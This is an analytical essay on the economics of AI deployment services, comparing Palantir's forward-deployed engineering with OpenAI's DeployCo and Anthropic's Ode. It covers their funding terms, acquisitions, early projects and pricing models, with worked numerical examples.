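An ordinary consultancy that spends 2,000 hours building a system for one client will spend about as long building a similar one for the next, so its costs rise with its sales. Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020) argued that custom consulting is therefore worth less than packaged software, which a company can sell repeatedly.

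Palantir rotated its software engineers between customers' sites and product development. An engineer who had struggled with a factory's stock records could then build the solution into the main product. If a connection to a common accounting system takes 600 hours to write and 60 hours to adapt for each later customer, connecting ten customers takes 1,140 hours, an average of 114 each.

Palantir built such connections for the systems that large companies use to manage orders, stock and accounts. In the second quarter of 2020 a customer could start building applications on them in as few as four days, compared with as many as 45 a year earlier. That sets a best case against a worst case, so the true improvement was probably smaller. The average time before a customer could start working with its data is a better figure, and it fell more than five-fold in the same year, to 14 days. (The prospectus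 also warns, in its list of risks, that the software has "a lengthy implementation process", so 14 days was evidently only the beginning.)

Palantir reused its work most in aviation. Its work for Airbus grew into Skywise, a shared platform that by 2020 connected data from more than 100 airlines and 9,000 aircraft. Airlines fly the same aircraft, so they have much of the same data, as did the Chinese merchants who all used the same shop software.

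Anthropic hopes for similar reuse from its planned templates. A template for physician practices could include connections to the most common record systems, the insurers' forms, a procedure for testing drafts and a first set of rules for exceptions. The next network of practices would still have to grant access, choose its own test cases and persuade its staff to use the system. A bank would have little use for this template, so a venture that takes customers from every industry will have fewer chances to reuse its work.

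Building software for reuse also costs money. Palantir spent $1.5 billion on research and development between 2008 and 2019, when its revenue totaled $3.4 billion. It also warned that some customers might not accept its way of selling commercial software. If a customer wants everything built to order, little of the work can be reused for others.

The clearest sign that reuse was failing would be that engineer hours per customer did not fall. Only similar jobs should be compared, since a venture could lower its average by taking on smaller customers or raise it by selling more to each one. If the first authorisation system takes 2,000 hours and the tenth takes 1,800, the venture is a consultancy, but if the tenth takes 500, it has something closer to a product. Revenue growth alone would not show whether reuse was working, because a consultancy can also grow quickly by hiring, or by buying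 other firms for their engineers as both ventures planned to do.

### Whether AI will replace the engineers

Reuters pointed out the tension in AI developers recruiting the consultants AI was supposed to replace. That tension may be temporary, because the ventures' own models may soon do the job they are hiring for. AI agents now write much of the code that engineers used to write by hand. They are good at connecting two old databases, because a test can show whether the connection works. They can also read old documentation, suggest test cases and draft training material.

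But writing code is only part of the job. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours, including 400 hours of writing code, and agents cut those 400 hours to 80. The project still takes 680 hours. An agent cannot authorise itself to read patient records, and it will not know that an insurer expects a phone call unless somebody tells it. If the tool sends a wrong request and delays a patient's treatment, a person or a company has to answer for it. The code review backlog that Chen and Stratton found is a similar case.

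I find this answer convincing about the work, but less so about who should do it. The customer's own staff already have access, knowledge of the process and responsibility. According to Anthropic, they lacked the technical skill to build the system, but agents are making that skill easier to obtain. A clinic manager with a good coding agent might eventually not need an outside team. Even in 2020, Palantir reported that its established customers became more self-sufficient and built their own applications on its software.

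Outside engineers would still have some advantages, because they have seen the same model fail at other companies and know how to design tests that catch those failures. Cheaper projects could also bring in customers who could not afford one before, so demand for engineers might rise even though each project would need fewer of their hours.

Palantir's shares fell by about 30% in the first seven months of 2026. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp celebrates 93% revenue growth as stock soars* (Fore, 2026) linked the pressure on the shares to fears that businesses would replace services like Palantir's with off-the-shelf models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That had not happened by the summer. Palantir's American commercial revenue in the second quarter was 149% higher than a year earlier. This is good evidence that companies still wanted help fitting AI to their operations, but it doesn't show how many engineers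 each customer needed, because Palantir sells its software and engineers together.

### Karp's warning about the frontier labs

On Palantir's second-quarter earnings call on 3 August, chief executive Alex Karp attacked the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models. Fore reported that Karp mocked unnamed Silicon Valley competitors who "eat vegetables" and do not support the American military. Karp said Palantir's approach was the one that worked for large businesses, and that people now believed the company when it told them so. *Palantir (NASDAQ: PLTR) Q2 Revenue Nearly Doubles* (Prior, 2026) identified the targets as Anthropic and OpenAI. *‘Something has gone completely wrong’* (Moore, 2026) reported that Karp had criticised both companies in a heated interview a month before.

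For weeks, Palantir had been making the commercial argument behind the insults, that the labs' models perform less well for businesses and that the labs steal customers' private data. The labs dispute this. On the same August call, Taylor said customers were choosing "AI sovereignty over dependency". Palantir uses "sovereignty" to mean that a customer keeps control of its data and models, for example by training an openly available model on its own records. In November, 6ix recorded Taylor's example of L3Harris, which had found that such a model beat the frontier model it had been using and cut costs by 95% in preliminary results.

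Palantir sells the alternative, so it gains if customers believe the warning. One preliminary result from a customer it chose to mention is weak evidence about other tasks, and I have seen nothing in its public remarks that establishes the charge of theft. But customers may have reason to worry about dependency even without theft. Engineers who work inside a company learn how it prices a loan or schedules a factory, and when they reuse their work, they carry some of that knowledge to the next customer, who may be a competitor.

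The same worry applies to Palantir, whose engineers take what they learn from customers back into its main products. In *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp*, Stanciuc (2026) turned Karp's argument against Palantir, calling it "the company that owns the pipes". A bank that hires either kind of supplier would want its contract to state which parts of the finished system the engineers may reuse elsewhere.

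## The OpenAI Deployment Company

Palantir could afford to lose money on new customers because it kept the profits from those that stayed. At DeployCo, several parties share the losses and profits. DeployCo's engineers do the expensive early work, OpenAI sells the model that customers keep using, and outside investors supplied most of the cash. Because OpenAI owns most of DeployCo, it can profit from both the engineers' work and the model. It also appears to have promised the investors a high return even if DeployCo does badly.

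### Owners, investors and stated reasons

PE Insights' *OpenAI's 'DeployCo' wins $4bn from leading PE firms, FT says*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes the Deployment Company as a Delaware limited liability company in which OpenAI holds super-voting shares. These carry more votes than ordinary shares, so OpenAI could keep control even if others came to own more than half of the company.

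TPG led the investors, alongside Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield. OpenAI also named the investment firms B Capital, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Warburg Pincus and WCAS, as well as Goldman Sachs, the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank Corp. and the Spanish bank BBVA. The consulting firms Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey also invested. These are 15 of the 19 partners OpenAI counted.

The investors committed more than $4 billion in total, and they cannot withdraw it quickly. Ropes & Gray (2026), the law firm that acted for Advent and Bain Capital, calls DeployCo a "multi-year committed partnership". One person described the money to the Financial Times as "patient capital, locked up for five years". That suits a business that has to spend money on customers before it earns any from them.

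OpenAI is contributing about $500 million of its own cash, with an option to add $1 billion later. It is unclear whether the $4 billion includes this $500 million. Quartz attributed the whole $4 billion to outside investors, while TPG (2026) told its shareholders that it had committed more than $4 billion "together with OpenAI" and other firms.

OpenAI's main argument for DeployCo was that more than a million businesses had adopted its products and now needed help building them into their operations. Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, has called deployment, rather than the technology, the key bottleneck. David Trujillo, a TPG partner, agreed in TPG's *Bloomberg Deals* that the models could do far more than businesses knew how to use them for. Dresser and Trujillo are describing the same gap as Lin, but they are also selling the services meant to close it.

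OpenAI also expected to learn from the work. It said DeployCo would help it find solutions that succeed at one company and take them to others. An engineer who spends six months in an insurer's claims department will see the model fail in ways that no public test covers, and OpenAI can use that knowledge to improve its products. Karp's warning to customers was about this same transfer of knowledge.

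OpenAI said it needed a separate company because the work required its own operating model, pace and customer focus. A separate company can also raise $4 billion from investors without OpenAI selling them any of its own shares, a more practical reason that OpenAI did not mention.

### An engagement from diagnosis to production

In August TPG told its shareholders that DeployCo had begun work at Conservice, a utility management company in TPG's portfolio. The project covers bill intake, exception handling and quality control. TPG gave no further detail, but this outline shows how the procedure OpenAI described at the launch might run in such a company.

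The diagnostic comes first. Suppose that out of every 1,000 bills, 900 take a clerk one minute each and the other 100 take 20 minutes each, because a meter number is missing or the amount has doubled since last month. The easy bills take 900 minutes and the exceptions take 2,000, so the exceptions account for more than two-thirds of the labour. A demonstration in which a model reads a clean bill would look impressive, but it wouldn't show whether the model can handle those exceptions.

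The customer's managers have to help choose the workflows because the choice affects people's jobs. If a tool settles half the exceptions, someone must decide what the clerks who used to settle them will do.

The system the engineers build has to follow the customer's controls, such as rules on who may approve a payment. The engineers might let it approve a bill automatically if the amount is within 10% of the bill for the same month last year, and have it send everything else to a clerk with a note on what looks wrong. They would test it on old bills, run it alongside the clerks for a while, and then put it into production.

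Colin Jarvis, who leads OpenAI's internal programme for forward-deployed engineers, said that a team usually has one to five engineers and that the work lasts from several months to several years. Some customers want only a proof of concept, while others want a full installation. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report of 31 July, as summarised by 赵 in *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”* ("A full push to deploy AI in business: after Microsoft, OpenAI sets up an 'FDE company'").

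OpenAI did not say in its launch statement how DeployCo would charge or who would maintain a system after the engineers left. Both matter to a customer, because a supplier that charges by the day earns more from a slow project, and any such system needs maintenance.

### The credit-risk tool at BBVA

The most detailed account of a result comes from BBVA. A team at the bank had spent several months on an AI application to analyse credit risk, the chance that a borrower will not repay. Fran Martínez López, the bank's head of risk transformation, said an OpenAI engineer then showed the team a different way to build it, which included adding AI agents to review the output of other agents. Zhao reports that the tool's accuracy rose from less than 60% to 80%.

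Review of this kind can work because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, one agent might read a company's accounts and write that its debt is three times its annual profit. A second agent, which has not seen the first one's reasoning, looks up both figures and redoes the division. If the first agent gets 60 of 100 cases right, and the review corrects 24 of the 40 errors but spoils four of the correct answers, the tool ends up with 80 right. The gain shrinks if both agents use the same model and misread the same footnote.

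This is fairly good evidence of a skills shortage, because the bank had a team, a model and several months, and still lacked a design that one visiting engineer knew. But López's account also suggests that much of what BBVA received was advice on how to build such tools. OpenAI could put a lot of that advice in a manual or a training course, and coding agents will probably learn to suggest the same design.

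The rise in accuracy is weak evidence of profit. 赵 does not explain what counted as accurate, or how BBVA's human analysts would have scored on the same cases. Somebody still has to check the work of a tool that is wrong one time in five, and the extra agents add to the cost of every case. If an analyst needs 40 minutes to check a case that used to take an hour, the bank saves a third of the time, but it saves none if the analyst has to start again from the original documents.

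The kind of error matters as well. Suppose the tool's answers fed straight into lending decisions, and each wrongly refused loan cost the bank €2,000 in lost profit while each wrongly approved one cost €50,000. A tool that made 40 errors in 100 cases, all of them refusals, would cost the bank €80,000. A tool that made only 20 errors, 18 refusals and two approvals, would be much more accurate but would cost the bank €136,000.

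The project also had no comparison group. BBVA's team might have reached 70% or 80% by itself with a few more months or a newer model. BBVA is an investor in DeployCo as well as a customer, so it has some interest in presenting the project as a success. The engineer apparently came from OpenAI's internal programme, so the project is evidence about the method, not DeployCo's own performance.

### Tomoro, Northslope and the first customers

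DeployCo planned to get most of its first engineers by buying firms that already employed them. The first was Tomoro, which had built AI systems for clients including the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games developer Supercell. OpenAI gave no price in its announcement. Axios wrote on launch day that DeployCo had "already bought" Tomoro, but the purchase was not yet complete, and OpenAI expected that to take some months.

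On 8 July, OpenAI said that DeployCo had agreed to make its second purchase, Northslope, another firm that helps businesses apply AI. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* that OpenAI did not disclose the terms and that regulators still had to clear the deal.

Dina wrote that Northslope adds hundreds of forward-deployed engineers, but 赵 wrote that the purchase brought the total into the hundreds. Tomoro accounts for about 150, so Northslope could be much smaller if 赵's account is right. 赵 treats both firms as acquired but does not mention whether either deal had closed by the end of July. OpenAI was also lending DeployCo some of its own engineers while DeployCo grew.

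DeployCo's leaders came from OpenAI as well. Brad Lightcap, until recently OpenAI's chief operating officer, was managing DeployCo when it raised its money and had already overseen the hiring of dozens of engineers. Its chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, had led a team of more than 100 forward-deployed engineers at OpenAI. Their backgrounds should make it easier for DeployCo to work with OpenAI's researchers, one of its selling points.

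If DeployCo has 500 engineers and all of them are on projects, in teams of one to five, it could serve between 100 and 500 customers at a time. OpenAI's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so even 500 customers would be less than a quarter of them, and DeployCo also wants customers from outside that group.

DeployCo had to choose its customers, and accounts differ on which companies it would favour. PE Insights expected its main clients to be the investors' portfolio companies. According to 赵, DeployCo was still selecting its first customers at the end of July and would favour companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time. TPG announced the Conservice project four days later. These accounts are consistent if DeployCo had started with one of its lead investor's companies while it was still selecting others.

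TPG said DeployCo's market was large enterprises, whereas Anthropic was targeting mid-sized companies. TPG's chief executive, Jon Winkelried, told analysts that DeployCo was "already unlocking value in our portfolio". In August, that claim was more of a forecast than a result, because TPG gave no revenue for DeployCo and no savings for Conservice, where the work had only begun.

On the same call, TPG's president, Todd Sisitsky, described a "tremendous disconnect" between the supply of forward-deployed engineers and the demand for them. If he is right, buying firms is a quick way for DeployCo to grow but does less to relieve the shortage. Tomoro's engineers, for example, were doing this work for Tesco before OpenAI bought the firm. The total supply rises only if DeployCo trains new people or makes existing engineers more productive.

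### What OpenAI guaranteed

In March, three people told Reuters that OpenAI was offering investors preferred equity, which pays its holders before common shareholders and so gives them some protection if the company does badly. Anthropic was offering common equity, without that protection. OpenAI also offered a guaranteed minimum return, meaning it would pay investors any shortfall. Every account puts the guaranteed return at 17.5%, but they differ on whether investors get that once or every year.

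Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (5 May) reported that the backers could leave after five years with "a 17.5% gain guaranteed by OpenAI", which sounds like a single gain for the whole period. The Financial Times, as relayed by PE Insights and Quartz, called it an annual return. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) also calls it annual, citing Reuters.

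The 17.5% is more likely an annual return. In the Reuters story of 23 March, printed in Khaleej Times as *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026), two people described the guaranteed return as significantly higher than on typical preferred instruments. Investors usually quote these returns by the year, and a total gain of 17.5% over five years is only 3.3% a year, which would not fit that description. Axios may have left out the word "annual".

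TPG invested partly through its Hybrid Solutions business, which suggests the same thing, because hybrid funds generally buy investments that fall between a loan and a share. This is still an inference. Quartz, PE Insights and The Decoder all repeat the same Financial Times report, so they count as one source. OpenAI did not mention the guarantee at the launch, and Sisitsky told analysts that TPG liked the structure of the investment but did not describe it.

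Axios reported a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, the value the parties agreed on for DeployCo before the new investment. Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI launches $10bn AI deployment venture with PE partners* supports this, citing a Bloomberg report that the $10 billion excludes the committed capital. Adding the $4 billion investment brings DeployCo's value to $14 billion, of which the investors own 4/14, or 28.6%.

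If 17.5% is the total gain, the investors must receive $4 billion × 1.175, or $4.7 billion. Their stake is worth that much once DeployCo is worth about $16.5 billion. If the gain is 17.5% a year, compounded over five years, they must receive $4 billion × 1.175⁵, or about $8.96 billion, and DeployCo would have to be worth about $31.4 billion. If their stake is worth less than the amount they must receive, OpenAI pays the difference.

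| DeployCo's value after five years | Value of the investors' stake | OpenAI owes, if 17.5% is the total | OpenAI owes, if 17.5% is annual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | $4.7 billion | $9.0 billion |
| $7 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $7.0 billion |
| $14 billion | $4.0 billion | $0.7 billion | $5.0 billion |
| $20 billion | $5.7 billion | Nothing | $3.2 billion |
| $31.4 billion | $9.0 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

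So if DeployCo kept its starting value, OpenAI would owe $700 million on one reading and nearly $5 billion on the other. On a third reading, the 17.5% is annual but does not compound, so the investors would be due $7.5 billion and OpenAI would owe $3.5 billion.

These calculations assume that all the money arrives on the first day, although investors often pay in stages. If half of it came two years later and earned the return for only three years, the annual guarantee would come to about $7.7 billion instead of $8.96 billion. The calculations also assume that DeployCo pays no dividends and issues no new shares, whether to staff or to the owners of firms it buys. They also leave out OpenAI's $500 million. If that were added to the $4 billion at the same price, the investors would own 27.6% and DeployCo would have to be worth about $32.5 billion.

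OpenAI might be able to pay the investors in DeployCo shares instead of cash. But if DeployCo were worth $14 billion, paying them their $8.96 billion would take 64% of the company, leaving OpenAI with a minority stake and its super-voting shares. If DeployCo were worth less than $8.96 billion, even all of its shares would not cover the payment.

A valuation of $31.4 billion is high for a services company. If buyers valued DeployCo at three times its annual sales, it would need sales of about $10.5 billion. At $1 million of sales per engineer, that would take more than 10,000 engineers, and in July it had only hundreds. If buyers saw it as a software company and paid ten times sales, about 3,100 engineers would be enough. The valuation therefore depends heavily on whether DeployCo can reuse its work, as Palantir learned to do.

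### Why OpenAI would accept such terms

The guarantee probably helped OpenAI get a $10 billion valuation for DeployCo before the investment. In May DeployCo had dozens of engineers and an agreement to buy Tomoro, so most of that valuation must have reflected what OpenAI brought to it, such as its name, its customers and access to its researchers. A buyer of ordinary shares would have to believe DeployCo was worth $10 billion, while an investor with a guarantee mainly has to believe that OpenAI will be able to pay. If the two sides had agreed on a $4 billion valuation without a guarantee, the same cash would have bought half of DeployCo instead of 28.6%. The $14 billion valuation after the investment is therefore poor evidence of what anyone thought the company was worth.

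OpenAI also keeps most of the gains if DeployCo does extremely well, because the deal caps the investors' profits. Axios did not learn the level of the cap. If it were 25% a year, the investors could receive at most $12.2 billion after five years. If DeployCo were then worth $70 billion, an uncapped 28.6% stake would be worth $20 billion, so the cap would leave the other $7.8 billion with OpenAI. Unless the cap is very high, it seems inconsistent with The Next Web's argument that a spectacular success would give the investors more than a conventional deal would.

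DeployCo can disappoint as an investment and still earn OpenAI money by bringing it customers who use its models every day. If DeployCo's value stayed at $14 billion, the guarantee would cost OpenAI about $1 billion a year for five years. To cover that from the 2,000 businesses its partners sponsor, OpenAI would need about $500,000 a year in extra profit from each. If only 400 of them became customers, it would need $2.5 million from each. A large bank might use enough AI to produce that profit, but a company of 200 people will not. Customers from outside the investors' portfolios would reduce the profit needed from each business.

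The joint venture probably helps OpenAI's accounts less than Reuters' sources suggested in March. The investors' cash pays for engineers, but a parent company normally has to include a business it controls in its own accounts. DeployCo's losses would therefore still appear in OpenAI's accounts, even if OpenAI attributed part of them to the outside investors. The Next Web expected accountants and regulators to ask whether the investment is a kind of debt. If it is, OpenAI has in effect borrowed $4 billion at 17.5% a year.

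OpenAI may have been under pressure to offer investors better terms than Anthropic, since both companies were courting investors at the same time. The guarantee is also riskier for OpenAI than the table suggests. DeployCo is most likely to fall short if businesses lose interest in AI services or switch to a rival's models, and either would probably hurt OpenAI's other sales when it had to pay the investors. The investors bear some of this risk too, because the guarantee is worth only what OpenAI can afford to pay in 2031.

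## Ode, Anthropic's services company

Anthropic took much less financial risk than OpenAI in setting up its services company. Reuters' sources said in March that Anthropic was offering investors no guaranteed return. If the final terms were the same and Ode fails, Anthropic will lose its own investment but owe the other backers nothing.

### Who paid, and what Anthropic owns

The backers committed $1.5 billion in all. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each put in $300 million and Goldman Sachs $150 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026) gives the same amounts, citing the Wall Street Journal. These total $1.05 billion, which leaves $450 million for the other five investors: General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Apollo Global Management,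 Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

Anthropic therefore supplied about 20% of the money. If every investor paid the same price per share, Anthropic owns about a fifth of Ode. But the partners didn't say in their announcements how they divided the shares, and Anthropic may have received extra shares for contributing its name and engineers.

A minority stake would also help Anthropic's accounts. A company that owns a fifth of another business and does not control it normally reports only its share of the profit or loss. If Ode lost $200 million in a year, Anthropic would report $40 million of that loss. OpenAI, by contrast, has to include all of DeployCo's costs, so the financial motive Reuters' sources gave for the joint ventures fits Anthropic's deal better than OpenAI's.

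Anthropic can also lose its whole investment in Ode and still make a profit overall from sales of Claude. To recover $300 million over five years, it would need $60 million a year in extra profit from Ode's customers. If Ode had 400 customers, that would be $150,000 from each, far less than the $2.5 million each that OpenAI might need to cover its guarantee. But if Ode had only 40, Anthropic would need $1.5 million a year from each, which is a lot for a customer the size of a community bank.

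The other investors don't share in those sales, so their interests can differ from Anthropic's. Suppose a customer could run its new system on Claude for $400,000 a year or on a rival model for $250,000, with equally good results. An investor that owned the customer would want the cheaper model, but Anthropic would then lose $400,000 a year in revenue. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* that Ode's founders call their approach "Claude-first", which means using Anthropic's models where they can and rivals' where they can't. That rule doesn't settle which model to use when both work and one is cheaper.

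### Anthropic's reason, and what its medical example would be worth

Anthropic said it moved into services because demand for Claude had outgrown any single way of delivering it, and because mid-sized companies lacked the staff to install it themselves. In its example of the network of physician practices, Anthropic described the benefit as more time for patient care but didn't put a value on it.

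Suppose the network has 100 clinicians who work 220 days a year, and the tools save each of them half an hour a day, or 11,000 hours a year in total. If the network uses half of those hours for 20-minute appointments that bring in $120 each, it can offer 16,500 more appointments a year and earn about $2 million from them. If the clinicians go home half an hour earlier instead, the network earns nothing extra, although it may find it easier to keep them.

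The engineers would have built the same tools in either case, but the financial result depends on whether the network has patients waiting, rooms to see them in and managers willing to change the schedule. A supplier that wants a share of the gain therefore relies on decisions its customer makes after the engineers have finished.

### Fractional AI and its founders

On 21 May the venture, still unnamed, bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm that built custom AI systems. Chris Taylor, Eddie Siegel and Travis May had founded it in 2024 after working together at LiveRamp, a company that connects businesses' data. The buyers did not disclose the price.

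One of Fractional's earlier projects was for Airbyte, whose software moves data between other companies' programs. Each program needs its own connector, and writing one means reading the program's technical documentation. Fractional helped build a tool that reads the documentation and drafts the connector's settings, which a user then checks and edits. Few customers have a set of correct answers to test such a tool against, but Airbyte already had working connectors. The engineers could measure the tool's accuracy by comparing its drafts with them, according to the conference site AI Engineer.

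Fractional was an OpenAI partner before Anthropic's venture bought it. Pulse 2.0's *Fractional AI Acquires Fabius To Expand Applied AI Services* still described it as one when it acquired Fabius. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) reports that the sale ended an 11-month partnership, citing people familiar with the terms. The purchase therefore gave Anthropic a team and took one away from OpenAI. It also suggests that much of an engineer's skill in deploying one developer's models carries over to another's.

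Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced the name Ode with Anthropic and the company's leaders on 15 July. Taylor became chief executive and Siegel chief technology officer, the same jobs they had held at Fractional, the firm Ode bought. DeployCo's leaders, by contrast, came from OpenAI.

The investors had good reason to choose them. Blackstone (2026) said when it announced the purchase that Fractional had worked across its portfolio, and Tarim Wasim, a partner at Hellman & Friedman, cited Fractional's success in his firm's portfolio too. Two of the three lead partners had therefore seen the team at work. A chief executive hired from elsewhere would have had to recruit engineers and win over the investors' companies at the same time.

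Fractional's business was already similar to Ode's. In Future Nexus' *Fractional AI’s CEO Chris Taylor on Scaling the Unscalable* (2025), Taylor said the company had a niche serving private equity firms that wanted to add value to the companies they owned. Its engineers met for lunch twice a week to share what had worked and wrote the lessons into a playbook for new staff. Taylor said they got "a little faster" with each voice project, but every system was customised, and most of the effort went into the last part, fitting it to the client.

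This reuse is more modest than Palantir's, because Fractional mostly passed on experience instead of finished software. Taylor has since become more ambitious, telling TechCrunch in July that it was easy to imagine Ode as "a trillion-dollar company someday". If Ode were valued at ten times annual sales, which is generous for a services company, it would need $100 billion in annual sales to be worth that much. At $1 million of sales per engineer, that would take 100,000 engineers.

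### Casper Studios and the size of the team

Ode had about 160 engineers in August, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited on 26 August in *Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026). Ode gave no number at its July launch, but said that most of its staff held advanced degrees and had at least ten years' experience.

If each engineer costs $400,000 a year, a team of 160 costs $64 million a year, and $1.5 billion would pay for that team for 23 years. The backers must have expected Ode to grow much larger, by hiring or by buying more firms.

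Ode made its second acquisition on 20 August, buying Casper Studios, a consultancy that Jay Singh had founded in 2022 after about six years at LinkedIn. *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios* (Dina, 2026) reported that the partners again gave no price. *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* (Hornstein) described the deal as Ode's first acquisition since the July launch. It is unclear whether the Journal's count of 160 includes Casper's staff.

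Casper's speciality differed somewhat from Fractional's. It worked largely inside Anthropic's products, where it wrote skills (reusable instructions for a particular task) and connectors that link Claude to the software a company already uses. This can suit a customer that doesn't need a whole new system. Taylor said that chief executives had "a long tail of AI engineering needs".

The two firms had already worked together for Sphera, which sells software for managing operational risk. Ode built a custom internal tool, while Casper automated processes in customer support, consulting and project planning. Ode said the project reduced bottlenecks from time-consuming tasks by 70%, and *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026) repeated the figure. It's unclear what the 70% measures. If staff now spend three hours on a task that used to take them ten,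 the saving is large, but if only the waiting time fell, Sphera saved no labour.

Buying Casper also added less capacity than it seems to, because Casper was already helping customers install Claude. It had become an approved services partner in the Claude Partner Network in June, before Ode bought it. Fractional's engineers did switch from OpenAI, but neither purchase increased the total supply of engineers, and neither did DeployCo's.

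In October Anthropic announced a $100 million programme to train 10,000 deployment engineers at its customers and partners by the end of 2027, or $10,000 per engineer. Even if only a tenth of them become good at the job, they will outnumber Ode's August team by about six to one.

### Who bears the risk under each kind of fee

A supplier can charge for its engineers' hours, agree a fixed price for the project, or use outcome-based pricing, in which the fee depends on a measured business result. Who loses money when a project goes wrong depends on the pricing method.

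Suppose a supplier expects a project to take 5,000 hours. Each hour costs it $200, and it would bill the customer $300. It could instead charge a fixed $1.5 million, or charge $2.5 million if the system meets an agreed target and nothing otherwise. If 60% of such projects succeed, the outcome-based fee also averages $1.5 million.

| Type of fee | Work goes to plan and the system meets its target | Work takes 50% longer but the system meets its target | Work goes to plan but the system brings no benefit |
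|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Customer pays $1.5 million; supplier makes $0.5 million | Customer pays $2.25 million; supplier makes $0.75 million | Customer pays $1.5 million; supplier makes $0.5 million |
| Fixed | Customer pays $1.5 million; supplier makes $0.5 million | Customer pays $1.5 million; supplier breaks even | Customer pays $1.5 million; supplier makes $0.5 million |
| Outcome-based | Customer pays $2.5 million; supplier makes $1.5 million | Customer pays $2.5 million; supplier makes $1 million | Customer pays nothing; supplier loses $1 million |

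With an hourly fee, the customer bears the risk of both delays and a useless system, and the supplier earns more if the work takes longer. A fixed fee makes the supplier pay for delays, but only an outcome-based fee protects the customer from paying in full for a system that turns out to be useless.

A supplier that dislikes the risk might charge more for this protection, asking for $2.8 million instead of $2.5 million, which raises the average payment to $1.68 million. *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI* (Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, 2026) calls the extra amount a risk premium and argues that it is worth paying only if the result is evidence of how well the supplier worked. A bonus for higher sales gives engineers little reason to try harder if sales depend mostly on the economy.

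Ode should be able to bear this risk more easily than its customers can. With 40 projects on the terms in the table, it could expect about 24 to succeed and would rarely see fewer than 18. Even 18 successes would bring in $45 million against costs of $40 million. A mid-sized customer with one project has no others to offset a failure. The calculation assumes that projects fail independently, but one weakness in Claude could cause many of them to fail at once.

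Coding agents are also making hourly fees less informative. If they cut the project from 5,000 hours to 2,000, the hourly bill falls from $1.5 million to $600,000. Under a fixed fee, the supplier still collects $1.5 million, and its profit rises from $500,000 to as much as $1.1 million, less the cost of running the agents. The customer sees the same finished system and cannot tell how much work went into it. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos expect AI to widen this difference in knowledge between consultants and clients, at least at first. Fixed fees are attractive to an AI services company that expects its engineers to become faster, until competitors offer lower fees.

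The economists base the paper's case on standard economic theory and a comparison with what a few large firms have disclosed. They present the match as plausible support rather than proof. They also disclose that Accenture, one of the firms they discuss, made a general gift to Brynjolfsson's research lab at Stanford and that three of its executives helped inspire the framework.

### What Ode's customers were paying in November

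By November, Ode had several dozen customers, and most paid a fixed fee for Ode to develop and launch a custom tool. Fewer than 10% paid performance bonuses, and Ode wanted to increase that share.

These figures originate in The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*, but are taken here from a French summary, Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026). AI agents wrote the summary, and the site published it without a person reading it first. A second model checked the sources, but the summary or the translation could contain errors, so the exact numbers may be wrong. The general picture is more reliable because The Information, in its own introduction, describes private equity firms and AI developers as still working out how to charge.

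Some of Ode's executives had first proposed investing in customers alongside private equity firms. Taylor had suggested the same thing in 2025, with Fractional and an investment firm buying a business that was slow to set up new clients, speeding up the process with AI and sharing the gain in value. Blackstone's teams rejected the idea and preferred performance bonuses, usually tied to one division's target for EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). But all of Ode's customers from Blackstone's portfolio, at least six companies including the accounting firm Citrin Cooperman, were still paying fixed fees.

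About half of Ode's customers were companies in its investors' portfolios. Half were in software and business services, although the French sentence could mean half of only the customers outside those portfolios. Either reading does not fit well with Anthropic's stated reason. A software company usually has engineers, even if they have little experience with AI agents, and is unlike the community banks and regional health systems that Anthropic described. Ode may have started with the customers that Fractional knew, or with those that could begin fastest.

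Customers own the software that Ode builds for them and can keep using it, or even resell it, without paying royalties. Anthropic's own engineering team tries to keep ownership of the software it designs and license it to the customer, a condition some companies have refused. Ode's terms are therefore a selling point, and they partly answer Karp's warning about becoming dependent on a developer.

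They may also make Ode less profitable. Palantir earned its later profits by charging established customers every year for software it owned. After an Ode project, the customer has the software and Anthropic keeps selling it Claude, but Ode has been paid only once. Ode can sell maintenance or another project, and its engineers can use what they have learned, but it may not be free to install the same code at the next company. How much it can reuse depends on each contract's terms for common components.

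### The LogicGate project

LogicGate sells software that companies use to manage risk and comply with regulations. Before new customers can use it, somebody has to enter their rules, controls and approval procedures. According to Le Fil IA, this took 120 days. Ode built an agent that reduced it to 90 days or fewer, for a fixed fee of a few million dollars.

LogicGate owns all the intellectual property in the agent and is selling the agent to other companies, with a public launch planned for the end of November. The two companies said in their announcement, *Ode with Anthropic and LogicGate Announce Partnership to Scale Expert-Led Client Outcomes*, that the project would help customers build and update their compliance programmes faster. LogicGate's chief executive, Diego Panama, said the agent would free staff for work that needed their expertise. The announcement did not include a fee or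 any results.

A cut from 120 days to 90 is a 25% improvement, which is useful but far from the best results Taylor described in 2025, when he said AI could often reduce configuration work from six months to days. It is also unclear whether 120 days was an average, how many customers have used the agent, or whether they were simpler to set up than earlier ones.

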